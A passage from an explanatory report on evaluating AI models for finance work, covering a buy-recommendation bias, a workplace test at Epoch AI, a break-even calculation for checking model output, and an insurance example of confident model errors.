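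One possible cause of the tilt toward buy recommendations is that the training material included research from brokers, who recommend buying more often than selling. Wang and colleagues don't claim to know the cause, because the training data isn't fully public. The stocks all come from one market on one date, so the exact ratios might differ for other markets or dates. A question with a single right answer would not reveal this tilt, so a firm that fine-tunes a model should compare its buy and sell recommendations before and after.

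### Tests in the workplace

The most direct test is to give models an organisation's own work and apply its own standards. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, did this at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress. None of the six models tested met the institute's standard for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities. However, Epoch AI isn't a finance firm, and a model can be useful without meeting that standard.

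A bank could run a similar test on work its analysts have already finished. It would also have to measure how long people take to check and correct the model's work. Suppose a task takes an analyst 60 minutes, checking the model's version takes 20, and a faulty version means doing the task again. If the model gets 40% of the tasks fully right, the average time is:

20 + 0.6 × 60 = 56 minutes

That saves four minutes per task. If the model gets 20% right, the average is 68 minutes, which is longer than the analyst would take alone. The model has to get a third of the tasks right to break even, or half if checking takes 30 minutes.

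This calculation assumes that the checker finds every mistake. In an insurance example from Surge AI, models placed a house inside a storm's hail zone although the map showed it outside, missed hail damage in the photographs, and confidently presented their conclusions in a neat table. A checker would have to go back to the map and photographs to find the errors, which could take almost as long as assessing the claim from scratch.
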